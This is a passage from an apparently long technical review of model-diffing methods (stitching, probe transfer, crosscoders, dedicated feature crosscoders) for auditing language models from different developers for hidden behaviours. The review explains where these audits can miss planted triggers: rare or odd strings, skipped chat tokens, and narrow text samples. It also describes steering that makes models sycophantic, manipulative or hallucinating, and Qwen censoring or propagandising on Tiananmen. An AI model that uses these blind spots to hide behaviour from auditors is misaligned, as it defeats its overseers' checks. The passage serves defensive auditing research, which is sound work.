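or zero if the original score is below τ. For example, a raw CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. A measure based on neighbours held up much better. It takes the 10 items closest to each item in both models and counts how many appear on both lists, and its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are near each other but not on how far apart they are.

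Shi and colleagues dispute part of this, arguing that correcting the best score over all layers can remove a real trend because the chance level of that score depends on the models' internals. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the model, the trend kept its original direction after correction. They therefore consider it an open question whether overall geometry converges.

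They also examined the argument in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) that models do agree on a global structure, the shortest network of links that connects all the items. About 88% of the links the models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure adds little to the evidence from neighbours.

Most of these results compare language models with vision models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with each other, at sizes from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, which is closer to the problem of screening releases. Its findings are less encouraging. Models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, higher than the 0.612 of trained models, so much of the similarity between two transformers may come from their shared design rather than from anything they learned. The trained models were most similar in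 the layers that process the input, which come before those that determine the answer. A tendency to deceive or censor presumably depends at least partly on the later layers.

Researchers still disagree about what the evidence for convergence shows. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls that evidence overwhelming but notes that different similarity measures give inconsistent results. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the same evidence fits a much weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. The weaker claim would be enough for model diffing, which needs shared structure but not a shared model of reality. However, even a corrected CKA of 0.9 would be an average over many texts and would not show which features the models share.

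### Matching individual features

Researchers can match features by training a sparse autoencoder on each model and then pairing features that are active at the same time. They can't pair them by direction, because the two models have different activation spaces. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) ran the same text through both models and matched each feature in one with the feature in the other whose strength rose and fell most closely with it. This requires the same tokens in both models, so they used only models with the same tokeniser, such as Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

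They then removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose strongest examples had no keyword in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. Usually 10% to 30% of the pairs remained, but only 7% did for Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, which are closely related. These percentages don't measure how many features the models share, since the filters also removed genuine matches between punctuation features.

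The remaining pairs had a similar arrangement in the two models. The middle layers of the Gemma 2 models scored 0.70 on a measure of how well two sets of directions line up after a linear transformation, against 0.009 for random pairings. They scored only 0.195 on a stricter measure, which compares the distances between features within each model. Gröger and colleagues similarly found that models agree less on distances than on other relations. Some groups of concepts matched better than others. Features for emotions scored 0.83 on the first measure in two small Pythia models, but features for countries in Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 did not score clearly higher than random pairings.

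Lan and colleagues used only 10,000 to 30,000 tokens of text for each of their main comparisons. A feature that is active on one token in 100,000 would probably never have appeared, so the study provides very little evidence about rare features.

A feature may also lack a match because of the autoencoder's random initialization, as Paulo and Belrose showed by comparing seeds. A careful study would first measure how often features recur across seeds within each model, then check whether they match less often between models. The 30% overlap that Paulo and Belrose found on Llama 3 8B can't be directly compared with the 10% to 30% from Lan and colleagues, because the two studies used different matching methods.

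Paulo and Belrose also found that larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced the overlap between seeds, while longer training increased it. Autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty were more stable than those with TopK. The features that were active least often were the most likely to appear in only one run, although some frequent features were unstable too. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, unstable features mostly respond to surface forms, such as a particular string of characters, which could trigger a hidden behaviour.

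### Features that several models learn together

Another approach is to train the autoencoders jointly so that they share one dictionary from the start. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this for models of about 1 billion parameters from four families: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each model had its own encoder and decoder, but a given feature number referred to the same feature in all four. On average, the shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much of the variation in activations as separate dictionaries did. The correlation between a feature's strength in one model and its strength in another was 1.8 times as high as for features that were trained separately and matched afterwards.

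Training partly explains this agreement, because it rewarded the models for using the same features on the same text. It explains the shared labels less well, since it did not optimise for meaning. For 88 of the 90 features that Ognev and colleagues examined, one description fitted all four models. They also froze the dictionary and attached new models to it, including Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B, by training only an encoder and decoder for each. This method reconstructed Hunyuan's activations about as well as an autoencoder of its own did.

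Features that respond to the same text can still play different roles. Ognev and colleagues scored each feature on how well it captured patterns in the input and how strongly it influenced the output. These scores had correlations of 0.52 and 0.48 between models, so a feature that influences one model's output may do much less in another. Their search for features that represented the same concept in all four models was also less successful than the label results might suggest. They started with 13 families of concepts from earlier studies. Most candidate features failed, often because they tracked a related topic instead of the concept, and six passed.

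*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports partial overlap in a different group of models (Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3). For 590 candidate features from a dictionary of 32,768, it compared lists of the inputs that activated each feature most strongly in different models. The median Jaccard overlap, the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on either, was 0.569. If each list had 100 inputs, about 73 would appear on both. This is substantial agreement, but the 590 features make up under 2% of the dictionary.

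Joint training can also make models look more alike than they are. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) suggests that the standard method overestimated how much structure a mixture of experts and an ordinary transformer shared, because their activations differed substantially. Activations often differ in this way between models from different developers.

### How model stitching moves a feature

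Model stitching needs no shared dictionary. It learns a simple map that carries one model's activations into another's activation space, in three steps.

1. Run the same texts through models A and B and record an activation from each at matching points, such as the end of a sentence if the tokenisers differ.
2. Find the matrix M and offset b for which M·h_A + b comes as close as possible to h_B, where h_A and h_B are the paired activations. "Close" usually means the smallest total squared error. This is ordinary linear regression, with a vector as the output instead of a single number.
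3. To move a feature with direction d from A to B, compute M·d. The offset drops out because a direction is a difference between two activations.

Suppose model A's activations have two entries and model B's have three, and the fitted matrix M has the rows (0, 1), (2, 0) and (1, 1). M then maps the direction (1, 0) in A to (0, 2, 1) in B. Researchers can add this direction to B's activations and see whether B's behaviour changes in the same way as A's.

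A probe has to be transferred differently from a steering direction, because it reads an activation instead of changing it. The researcher fits a second map, from B to A, and applies the original probe to B's converted activations. In practice, the map and the probe combine into a single new probe for B. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, transferred each kind of direction by the other's rule and found that each transfers well only by its own rule.

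### Stitching within a family

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, stitched together smaller and larger models from the same family. They trained maps to convert activations between the two models in both directions at once, with an extra penalty when converting an activation to the other model and back didn't recover the original. They then ran the early layers of one model, converted the activations, and used the later layers of the other model to finish the prediction. The table gives the average next-token loss, where lower is better.

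| Models | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Smaller, then larger | Larger, then smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Stitching GPT-2 small into GPT-2 medium gave almost the same loss as GPT-2 small alone. Chen and colleagues describe the results in general as close to the original models' performance, but this overstates the Gemma result. Starting in the 2B model and finishing in the 9B model gave a loss of 3.28, much worse than either model alone.

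Features moved from a smaller model also cannot cover all of a larger model's dimensions. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 entries in each activation and Gemma 2 9B has 3,584, so features moved from the 2B model can cover at most 2,304 of the 9B model's dimensions. The larger model may use the rest for concepts that the smaller one lacks. The same limit would apply between developers, where features moved from gpt-oss-120b could cover at most 2,880 of DeepSeek-R1's 7,168 dimensions. An entire dictionary moved from a smaller model therefore worked worse than one trained on the larger model, although in the Pythia pair, using the moved dictionary as a starting point cut the compute needed to train the larger model's dictionary by 30% to 50%.

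Individual tools transferred better. Averaged over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on Pythia 70M was about as accurate on Pythia 160M as a probe trained on Pythia 160M itself. Chen and colleagues also transferred directions between the two Gemma models to make the target model answer in another language. These worked almost as well as the target model's own directions for some languages and hardly at all for others. They tended to work better for more common languages. This is an early sign that stitching may be least reliable for rare features.

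How well a feature transferred also depended on its type. In GPT-2, structural features, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while features for meaning tended to transfer either very well or badly. A safety tool would mostly depend on features for meaning, so a good average result doesn't guarantee that any particular feature it uses will transfer well.

### Probes and steering between developers

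Each of those models shared its tokeniser and training data with a related model. Sadeghi and Becker tested models from three developers: Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (Meta), Qwen3.5-9B (Alibaba) and Gemma 3 12B (Google). They used 12,800 neutral texts from Wikipedia to fit a map from each model to each of the others. They then used the maps to transfer directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment, which gave 12 tests.

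Their probes' scores are the probability that a probe ranks a random text with the property above one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' own probes scored between 0.96 and 0.98. In every test, the moved probes kept 81% to 91% of the advantage over chance of the target model's own probe. This is the best evidence so far that some tools can be moved between different developers' models, because the maps were made without the labelled examples.

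The loss can matter more in use than these percentages suggest. If a model's own probe scores 0.97 and a moved probe keeps 85% of its advantage, the moved probe scores 0.90. If each probe's readings for both kinds of text follow bell curves of equal width, and the operator accepts false alarms on 1% of harmless texts, the original probe would catch about 63% of real cases and the moved one about 30%. A moved probe may therefore be good enough to rank texts for human review but too weak to block requests automatically.

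Steering transferred less reliably. Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions at strengths that equally disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text, so that a direction could not appear more effective just by being more disruptive. The moved steering directions had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own directions, and did worse than the moved probes in 11 of 12 tests. However, nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by thresholds the researchers had set in advance. Some of the weakness may also come from the maps rather than from a real difference between the models.

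Even within one model, the best direction for detecting a concept was usually not the best one for steering the model's output, because a probe can rely on correlations that don't affect that output. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe's direction had 21% to 64% of the effect of steering along the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. So if an auditor moves a probe to a new model and steering with it does nothing, the new model may still represent the concept.

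Other work suggests that an even simpler map may sometimes be enough. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fitted a rotation between models on one set of concepts and tried to steer with concepts that were not used in the fitting. It concludes that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. This is a stronger claim than saying that a good linear map exists, because a rotation can't stretch or squash the space.

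### When a probe transfers for the wrong reason

A probe that has learned an incidental difference between its training examples may still transfer to other models. For example, if the deceptive prompts were longer than the honest ones, a probe that detected length would work in almost any language model, because all language models represent length. *Rift* (2026) reports that a deception probe transferred between model families, prompt formats and languages. When the deceptive and honest prompts had the same length, the transfer between languages held, but the transfer between families was less robust, and the result for Microsoft's Phi-3 remained unresolved. The evidence that models from different developers share a representation of deception is therefore weaker than the headline result suggests.

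Transfer is easier between models derived from the same base, but the same problem remains. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on base models from four families. The probes were about as accurate on versions of those models that had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1 or instruction-tuned. They clearly beat a classifier that saw only the words of the prompt on one set of test prompts, XSTest, but their advantage was much smaller on another, OR-Bench. Harmless prompts that sounded harmful were the hardest to classify.

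The same study found that the angle between two models' harmfulness directions poorly predicted whether a probe would transfer. The probes also needed a new threshold for each dataset. Anyone who reuses a probe on a new release therefore has to test it there on labelled examples, which makes reuse less convenient.

### How a good average fit can miss a rare feature

Stitching minimises the total error over all the tokens in the fitting text, so common features dominate the result. Suppose a researcher fits a map from A to B on 100,000 tokens, and B's activations have an average squared distance of 100 from their mean. The total variation is then 10 million. Suppose B also has a feature for a phrase that switches on a hidden behaviour, and that this feature is active on 10 of the tokens, at strength 5. If the map reproduces everything else perfectly but misses this feature, its total squared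 error is 10 × 5² = 250. It explains

1 − 250 / 10,000,000 = 99.9975%

of the variation, even though it has lost the feature completely.

The fitting method can make such a loss more likely. Sadeghi and Becker used ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large numbers in M to stop the map from fitting noise. If A has the same rare feature and it varies independently of the others, the map carries across roughly

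S / (S + λ)

of its strength, where S is the sum of the feature's squared strengths in the fitting text and λ is the size of the penalty. For the rare feature, S is 250, so a penalty of 1,000 leaves only 20% of it. A feature with the same strength on 10,000 tokens has an S of 250,000 and keeps 99.6%. Rescaling the moved direction can restore its length, but it also amplifies any errors in the other dimensions.

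Real maps are much less accurate than the one in this example. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48% to 70% of the variation on neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. The probes still transferred fairly well, so a particular feature can carry over even when the overall fit is poor. The fit score is therefore a poor guide to individual features, whether it is high or low. Shared dictionaries have a similar weakness, and Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that their averages give little weight to behaviour on rare tokens.

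A failed match can mislead an auditor in two ways. If both models have the feature but the map doesn't match the two versions, the feature may look exclusive to one model and cause a false alarm. If a probe for the feature weakens when transferred to the new model, the auditor may wrongly conclude that the new model is safe. Adding texts that activate the feature to the data used to fit the map would help with both problems, but an auditor searching for unknown behaviours can't choose those texts in advance.

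## Building one feature dictionary for two unrelated models

In February 2026, Jiralerspong and Bricken used crosscoders to look for differences between models from different developers. They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Earlier crosscoder studies had mostly compared a base model with a fine-tuned version of itself.

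### Recording and pairing the activations

They first chose a middle layer in each model and recorded the residual stream there. The second comparison used layer 12 in gpt-oss-20b, whose activations have 2,880 entries, and layer 16 in DeepSeek's model, whose activations have 4,096. They ran the same text through both models. Half of it came from FineWeb, a collection of English web pages, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots.

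The alignment program then pairs the two models' activations, even though their tokenisers can split the same text differently. For example, model A's tokeniser might keep "1989" whole while model B's splits it into "198" and "9".

1. It compares "1989" with "198" and finds that they differ.
2. Model B's piece is shorter, so the program adds model B's next token, "9".
3. Both sides now spell "1989", so the program pairs A's activation for "1989" with B's activation for "9". It discards B's activation for "198".

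It keeps the last token's activation because attention lets a model combine information from earlier tokens there. Jiralerspong and Bricken hope that this activation captures the meaning of the whole piece of text, but they did not test this separately.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tried the program on 1,000 text samples. It aligned 992 for Llama and Qwen, and 991 for gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek's model. When it can't find a match, it keeps what it has aligned and abandons the rest of the sample. Seven of the failures in each comparison were chats, and many involved curly quotation marks, emoji or characters used to draw boxes. They argue that such failures matter little because 100 million tokens will contain plenty of similar text that does align. This is reasonable for common features, but someone who plants a hidden trigger in a model might choose an odd string of characters, which is the kind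 of text most likely to fail to align.

The program also skips whitespace and special tokens, including the markers that show where a chat message starts. If a model represents some behaviour mainly at the marker that opens its reply, the crosscoder never receives those activations. The 99% success rate doesn't include this loss.

### Putting two models on the same scale

Activations are much longer vectors in some models than in others. Training minimises squared error, so a model with activations ten times as long could count a hundred times as much. To prevent this, Jiralerspong and Bricken multiplied each model's activations by a constant that made their median length

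√((m + n) / 2)

where m and n are the numbers of entries in the two models' activations. This gives 64 for Llama and Qwen, which both have 4,096 entries, and about 59 for the other pair. They also excluded from the loss any activation more than twice as long as the median in its batch. Some of Qwen's were ten times the median, especially at the first token of a text. The exclusion stops a few extreme activations from dominating training, but it also means that the crosscoder learns nothing from them.

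In the four models that Ognev and colleagues used for SharedSAE, typical activation lengths differed by a factor of about a thousand. When they added up the models' raw feature strengths to decide which features to keep, Gemma 3 had 93% of the influence and Qwen3 had 7%, leaving almost none for Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2. The imbalance did not show up in the training loss. Dividing each model's strengths by their overall size before adding them gave every model about 25%.

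### The standard crosscoder

For each pair of activations, the crosscoder computes one list of feature strengths and uses it to reconstruct both:

xᴬ ≈ bᴬ + f₁d₁ᴬ + f₂d₂ᴬ + …

xᴮ ≈ bᴮ + f₁d₁ᴮ + f₂d₂ᴮ + …

Here xᴬ and xᴮ are the two activations, each b is a constant offset, and dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ are the directions of feature i in models A and B. Both lines use the same strengths f but different directions. The directions for A and B can have different numbers of entries, so the method works even for models whose activations differ in size. Each model also has its own encoder, and the crosscoder averages the two encoders' results to get each feature's strength.

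Lindsey and colleagues trained the original version with the loss

loss = ‖error in A‖² + ‖error in B‖² + λ × Σ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

where ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector and λ sets the size of the penalty. Adding the two lengths separately encourages exclusive features. For example, suppose a feature's direction has length 4 in A and 0.4 in B. Shrinking B's direction to zero reduces the sum of the lengths by 0.4. If the penalty treated the two directions as one long vector, its length would fall only from about 4.02 to 4, so training would have little reason to remove B's small remainder.

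Jiralerspong and Bricken replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of feature strengths in each batch and sets the rest to zero. Each batch had 2,048 pairs and kept 409,600 strengths, an average of 200 per pair, so complicated passages could use more features than simple ones.

After training, researchers sort the features by relative decoder norm:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

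If a feature's direction is (3, 4) in model A and (0, 0, 1) in model B, the lengths are 5 and 1, so R is 5/(5 + 1), or about 0.83. A value near 1 means the feature contributes almost only to A, a value near 0 means almost only to B, and 0.5 means equally to both. The number of features counted as "exclusive" to one model depends partly on the cut-offs researchers choose. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 0.8 and 0.2 in their tests on artificial data, while Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues used 0.95 and 0.05 in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*.

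On Llama and Qwen, the standard crosscoder found few features that clearly belonged to only one model. Even the most extreme features contributed something to the other model. The 500 that leaned most towards Llama had an average R of 0.888, which makes Llama's direction about eight times as long as Qwen's. The 500 that leaned most towards Qwen averaged 0.165, which makes Qwen's direction about five times as long as Llama's.

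The measure can mislead in other ways. If researchers scale activations so that each entry has a typical size of 1, a model with more entries has longer vectors, which makes its features look more important. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) corrects for this by dividing each length by the square root of the number of entries. Jiralerspong and Bricken avoid the problem by giving both models' activation vectors the same median length. *fmxcoders* found that in crosscoders trained on several layers of one model, the directions had similar lengths across the layers, although only one or two layers effectively determined each feature's activity. If the same happens between models, some features with an R near 0.5 may depend mostly on one model.

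Researchers sometimes compare the directions of a feature's decoder vectors in the two models as well as their lengths. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* found many features whose vectors had similar lengths but unrelated directions, and presented this as evidence that the standard crosscoder overestimates what the models share. This is weak evidence for separately trained models, because the orientation of each model's residual stream is arbitrary.

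### Why joint training favours shared features

A standard crosscoder tends to overlook exclusive features because, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain, shared ones reduce its loss more. Suppose a feature removes 10 units of error and adds 4 units of penalty for each model it appears in. An exclusive feature then lowers the loss by 6 and a shared one lowers it by 12, but each takes up one place in the dictionary, so training fills the places with shared features first. BatchTopK has the same bias, since a shared feature uses one of the 200 active places and reduces the error in both models.

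Exclusive features can compete for places in the dictionary by being active on more text. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a small Claude model with its fine-tuned version, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. They reproduced the pattern with artificial data. The difference in activity appeared in a dictionary with 1,024 places and 700 concepts to learn, even though it had more places than concepts, but not in one with 4,096 places and 450 concepts. They expect dictionaries for real models to have too few places, because even their largest ones fall far short of covering everything in a model. They describe all these results as preliminary.

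To fix this, they designated 10,000 of about 250,000 features as shared and made each one point in the same direction in both models. They gave these features only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty, so that the features would absorb most of what the models have in common. After this change, most of the exclusive features in their comparisons had a clear meaning.

The settings did not work for unrelated models. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* tried the same method on two small models trained from scratch and needed a penalty of about 70%, because 10% to 20% gave poor reconstructions. Requiring a feature to point the same way in both models is also hard to justify when neither model was derived from the other, and it makes no sense when their activations have different sizes.

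### Reserving features for each model

A dedicated feature crosscoder, or DFC, divides the dictionary before training starts. For gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek's model, Jiralerspong and Bricken divided 131,072 features into three sets:

| Set | Features | Share of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved for gpt-oss-20b | 6,554 | 5% |
| Reserved for DeepSeek's model | 6,554 | 5% |
| Shared | 117,964 | 90% |

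Leaving out the constant offsets, the loss is

loss = ‖xᴬ − Σ fᵢdᵢᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − Σ fᵢdᵢᴮ‖² + 0.03 × auxiliary loss

Each sum covers only the shared features and those reserved for one model, A in the first sum and B in the second. The auxiliary loss trains "dead" features to reconstruct whatever the active features missed, so that they don't waste space in the dictionary. A feature counts as dead when it has not been active for 10 million tokens in a row.

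A feature reserved for A has a direction of length zero in B, so its R is exactly 1. B's reconstruction error never affects the feature's training, so training doesn't push it to become shared. Reserving features does not make the dictionary worse by the usual measures. On Llama and Qwen, the DFC and the standard crosscoder both explained 81.7% of the variation in activations, and 5.0% of the DFC's features were dead, against 5.6% for the standard crosscoder. But the 18.3% that neither dictionary explained could include a behaviour that matters.

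The size of the reserved sets is a setting, so it can't show how different two models are. A DFC trained on two copies of the same model would still have 6,554 features reserved for each copy. A reserved feature can also represent something that both models have, and some concepts did turn up in both reserved sets. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore checked exclusivity separately, using stitching to see whether a feature had the same effect in the other model. Passing this check shows only that the other model has no direct linear counterpart to the feature. That model may still represent the concept in another form, such as across several features.

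### Naming the features

The dictionary has too many features for people to label by hand. For each feature, Jiralerspong and Bricken collected the ten passages that activated it most strongly, marked the tokens that activated it, and asked Claude 4.1 Opus to describe what the passages had in common. They then gave the description to another instance of Claude, along with ten passages that strongly activated the feature and ten chosen at random, and asked which ones matched. They counted a feature as interpretable if Claude sorted at least 16 of the 20 passages correctly.

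This test can pass a label that is too broad. Suppose a feature is active only on text about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but its label is "text about China". Few of the ten random passages would mention China, so Claude would still sort nearly all 20 passages correctly.

Claude also decided which features deserved a closer look. Its instructions listed discrimination, censorship, deception, violence and several other concerns, and a general category for anything else concerning. Researchers then examined the flagged features and steered with some of them. This filtering limits the claim that the method can find unexpected behaviour. The crosscoder can represent a behaviour that nobody specified, but the list affects which features people look at, so a behaviour whose description sounds harmless might never reach them.

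### A test with known answers

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a real model, so Jiralerspong and Bricken built an artificial pair of models whose concepts they knew. They created 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in a space of 256 dimensions. The two models shared most of them, but about 51 belonged only to model A and another 51 only to model B. For each data point, they activated a few concepts at random strengths and added up their directions to make A's activation. They made B's the same way, but first applied a random linear transformation and a shift to the concepts so that B's space would be arranged differently.

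The researchers generated 800 million pairs and trained three crosscoders: a standard one, one with designated shared features, and a DFC. They counted a concept as recovered if a learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's true direction. Random directions in this space almost never come that close. Averaged over five random seeds, the DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the other two. Its advantage was clearest when the dictionary had fewer than 2,048 entries. All three learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the DFC's delay was shorter.

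The DFC also usually produced more false positives. Some of its reserved features represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this tradeoff acceptable for audits.

The comparison with designated shared features was probably unfair to that method, which requires a shared feature to point in the same direction in both models. The random transformation had given each shared concept a different direction in B. The DFC's advantage over the standard crosscoder is better evidence for it, because the standard crosscoder has no such requirement.

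The artificial data were also easier than real activations. Any shared concept in A had an exact linear counterpart in B, whereas linear maps between real models' activations are far from exact. The artificial data had about 390,000 pairs of activations for each concept, compared with about 760 for each feature in the dictionaries for real models. This could matter because the crosscoders learned exclusive concepts late. Every concept was active in at least one in every 10,000 pairs, so even the rarest appeared about 80,000 times. The test therefore can't show whether a DFC would find a feature that appears only a handful of times.

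### Moving persona vectors from Llama to Qwen

A list of exclusive features would mean little if the shared features didn't correspond between real models. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this correspondence with persona vectors, which are directions researchers can steer along to make a model act out a character trait. They found vectors in Llama for "evil", "hallucinating" and "sycophantic" behaviour using an existing method that doesn't involve a crosscoder, so the vectors were an independent test of the dictionary.

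To translate a persona vector v, they measured its cosine similarity with the Llama direction of every shared feature and chose the ten features with the highest values. They then took a weighted average of the same ten features' directions in Qwen:

v in Qwen = Σ wᵢdᵢᴮ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the cosine similarity for feature i. Finally, they rescaled the result to the length of the original vector. If two features had similarities of 0.38 and 0.26, for example, the first would count about one and a half times as much as the second.

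Steering with the translated sycophancy vector made Qwen flattering and overly agreeable, much as the original did to Llama. The hallucination vector made both models invent Nobel Prize winners. The evil vector made Llama dark and nihilistic, while its translation made Qwen manipulative and predatory, a looser match. None of the three vectors duplicated a feature in the dictionary, as the highest cosine similarities were 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination.

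Jiralerspong and Bricken call this strong evidence that the dictionary aligns the two models. It is encouraging, but they moved only three traits, in one direction, and judged the results from example answers without scoring them. They also don't report a control, such as a vector built from ten randomly chosen shared features. A control would be especially useful for hallucination, because the features closest to it had labels such as formal writing, corporate or legal language, and numbered lists. These features might make a model sound authoritative without corresponding to hallucination itself. The test also used only shared features, so it doesn't show whether the features in the reserved sets are exclusive.

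### How the choice of layer, partition and sparsity can hide a difference

Both comparisons used one layer from each model, so a badly matched pair of layers could make shared concepts look exclusive to one model. Lindsey and colleagues note that the right pairs of layers may be unknown when models differ a lot. They trained a crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of different sizes. The early layers of all three tended to share features, and so did the late layers, but the smallest model's middle layers grouped separately from those of the two larger models. Middle layers may therefore be the riskiest to pair when models differ in size, as gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek's 8B model do. Training a crosscoder on several layers at once can reduce this risk, but it takes more computation.

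Partition size affects what the DFC can find. If the reserved sets are too small, the dictionary has no room for narrow differences. If they are too large, they fill up with concepts that belong in the shared set. Jiralerspong and Bricken tried reserving 1%, 3% and 5% of the features for each of Llama and Qwen. They concluded that larger sets help, because the smaller ones found the broad political features but missed most of the narrower ones about China, such as a feature for Hong Kong's status. The evidence for this is thin. Three runs at 5% that differed only in random seed found five, two and two of the narrower features, while the single run at 3% found one and the run at 1% found none, so much of the difference between partition sizes could be luck.

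Sparsity involves a similar compromise. A crosscoder that can use too few features per token may merge separate concepts into one feature, while one that can use many is more likely to have features that represent fragments of a concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken began at 1,000 features per pair and reduced this to 200 over the first 5,000 of 100,000 training steps, which gave features time to form before the limit became strict. They list one limit for the whole dictionary, so the DFC seems to reserve places in the dictionary for exclusive features, but not places among the 200 active ones. Stronger shared features could still keep a weak exclusive feature from being active.

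The number of exclusive features is also a poor measure of how many differences there are between the models. Ognev and colleagues found two separate features for the word "United" in their shared dictionary, so two exclusive features may be parts of the same concept.

### What the text sample leaves out

A crosscoder can't find a feature that is never active in its training text. If a trigger phrase occurs once in every billion tokens, a sample of 100 million has only about a 10% chance of containing it, and one appearance would hardly be enough to learn from. The treatment of dead features makes this worse. A feature that is active once in every 20 million tokens would often go 10 million without activity, and the auxiliary loss would then start training it to represent something else.

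Small samples can also create false differences between models. Ognev and colleagues counted a model as using a feature if the feature was active on at least 0.1% of tokens. They sorted features into shared and single-model groups using 20,000 tokens, then repeated the count with 100,000. Of the features that had seemed specific to one model, only 22% still did, while 36% were shared and 42% fell below the threshold in every model. By contrast, 92% of the features that all four models had used in the small sample were still used by all four. Confirming that a feature is specific to one model therefore takes much more text than confirming that it is shared.

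The type of text matters as well as the amount. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues left chat transcripts out of a comparison between a base model and its fine-tuned version, the number of exclusive features fell by about 20%. Ognev and colleagues trained their dictionary on educational web pages and then tested it on Wikipedia articles, and their measures of feature sharing barely changed. But both sources are expository text, so the dictionary might not work as well on code or private messages.

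The sample that Jiralerspong and Bricken used has an obvious language gap, because the FineWeb half is in English. A Chinese model might avoid a political topic in Chinese but discuss it in English, and features that are active only when it avoids the topic in Chinese would be rare in the sample. Both models also had to read identical text, so the crosscoder learned from models reading existing text rather than generating their own. DeepSeek's model normally writes out long reasoning before it answers, and features specific to writing that reasoning may have rarely appeared.

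Web pages and chats probably also contain few examples of agent tasks, in which a model issues commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. A model that behaves well in conversation might misuse its access to a computer, and the crosscoder would have few examples in this sample from which to learn the features involved. Adding records of agent tasks would help, but developers use different formats for them. Many models mark the start of a command with a special token, and the alignment program would skip the activation at that token.

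## What comparisons between developers' models have found

Jiralerspong and Bricken reported four kinds of model-exclusive feature from their two comparisons. Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B each had a feature that affects how closely answers follow the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a feature for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is superior to other countries and has a special mission. gpt-oss-20b had one feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text and another for identifying itself as ChatGPT.

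Anthropic says the researchers chose these four models because they seemed well suited to testing whether a DFC could detect notable differences. The researchers also expected to find the political features, since earlier research had shown that a DeepSeek model refuses to discuss topics sensitive to the Party. Anthropic's post nevertheless presents the Party feature as an "unknown unknown", a risk that nobody had thought to test for. The copyright feature is a better example, because the researchers hadn't known about that difference beforehand. Two pairs chosen this way can't show how often the method would find something important in a typical new release.

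### Political features in Qwen and Llama

To test a feature, Jiralerspong and Bricken changed the activation at every token while the model answered:

x′ = x + α × s × d

Here x is the original activation, d is the feature's direction, s is the highest strength the feature reached in the training text, and α is the steering strength. Setting α to 1 adds the feature at strength s, and a negative α suppresses it.

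Without steering, Qwen3-8B declined to answer a question about 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. When the researchers suppressed the Party feature, the model described the protests, the use of the military and reports of civilian casualties. When they amplified the feature, it defended the government's actions as a way to maintain stability. Questions about Hong Kong and Xinjiang produced a similar pattern, although suppression barely changed the answer about Taiwan. Amplifying the feature on controversial topics in other countries made Qwen mention the Communist Party there too, so the feature doesn't seem to represent propaganda in general.

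This finding is the best supported, because suppression removed a behavior the unsteered model already shows and the answers stayed coherent. But the rating scale, which runs from 1 (open discussion) through 3 (smooth refusal) to 5 (obvious propaganda), doesn't measure accuracy, so the claim that suppression makes Qwen more truthful relies on example answers rather than scores.

The name "CCP alignment" also comes from the steering results. Claude had labelled the feature by topic rather than opinion, as text about Chinese human rights issues, political dissent and the persecution of activists and religious groups. The feature may therefore detect a sensitive subject, which Qwen then handles as it learned to during training.

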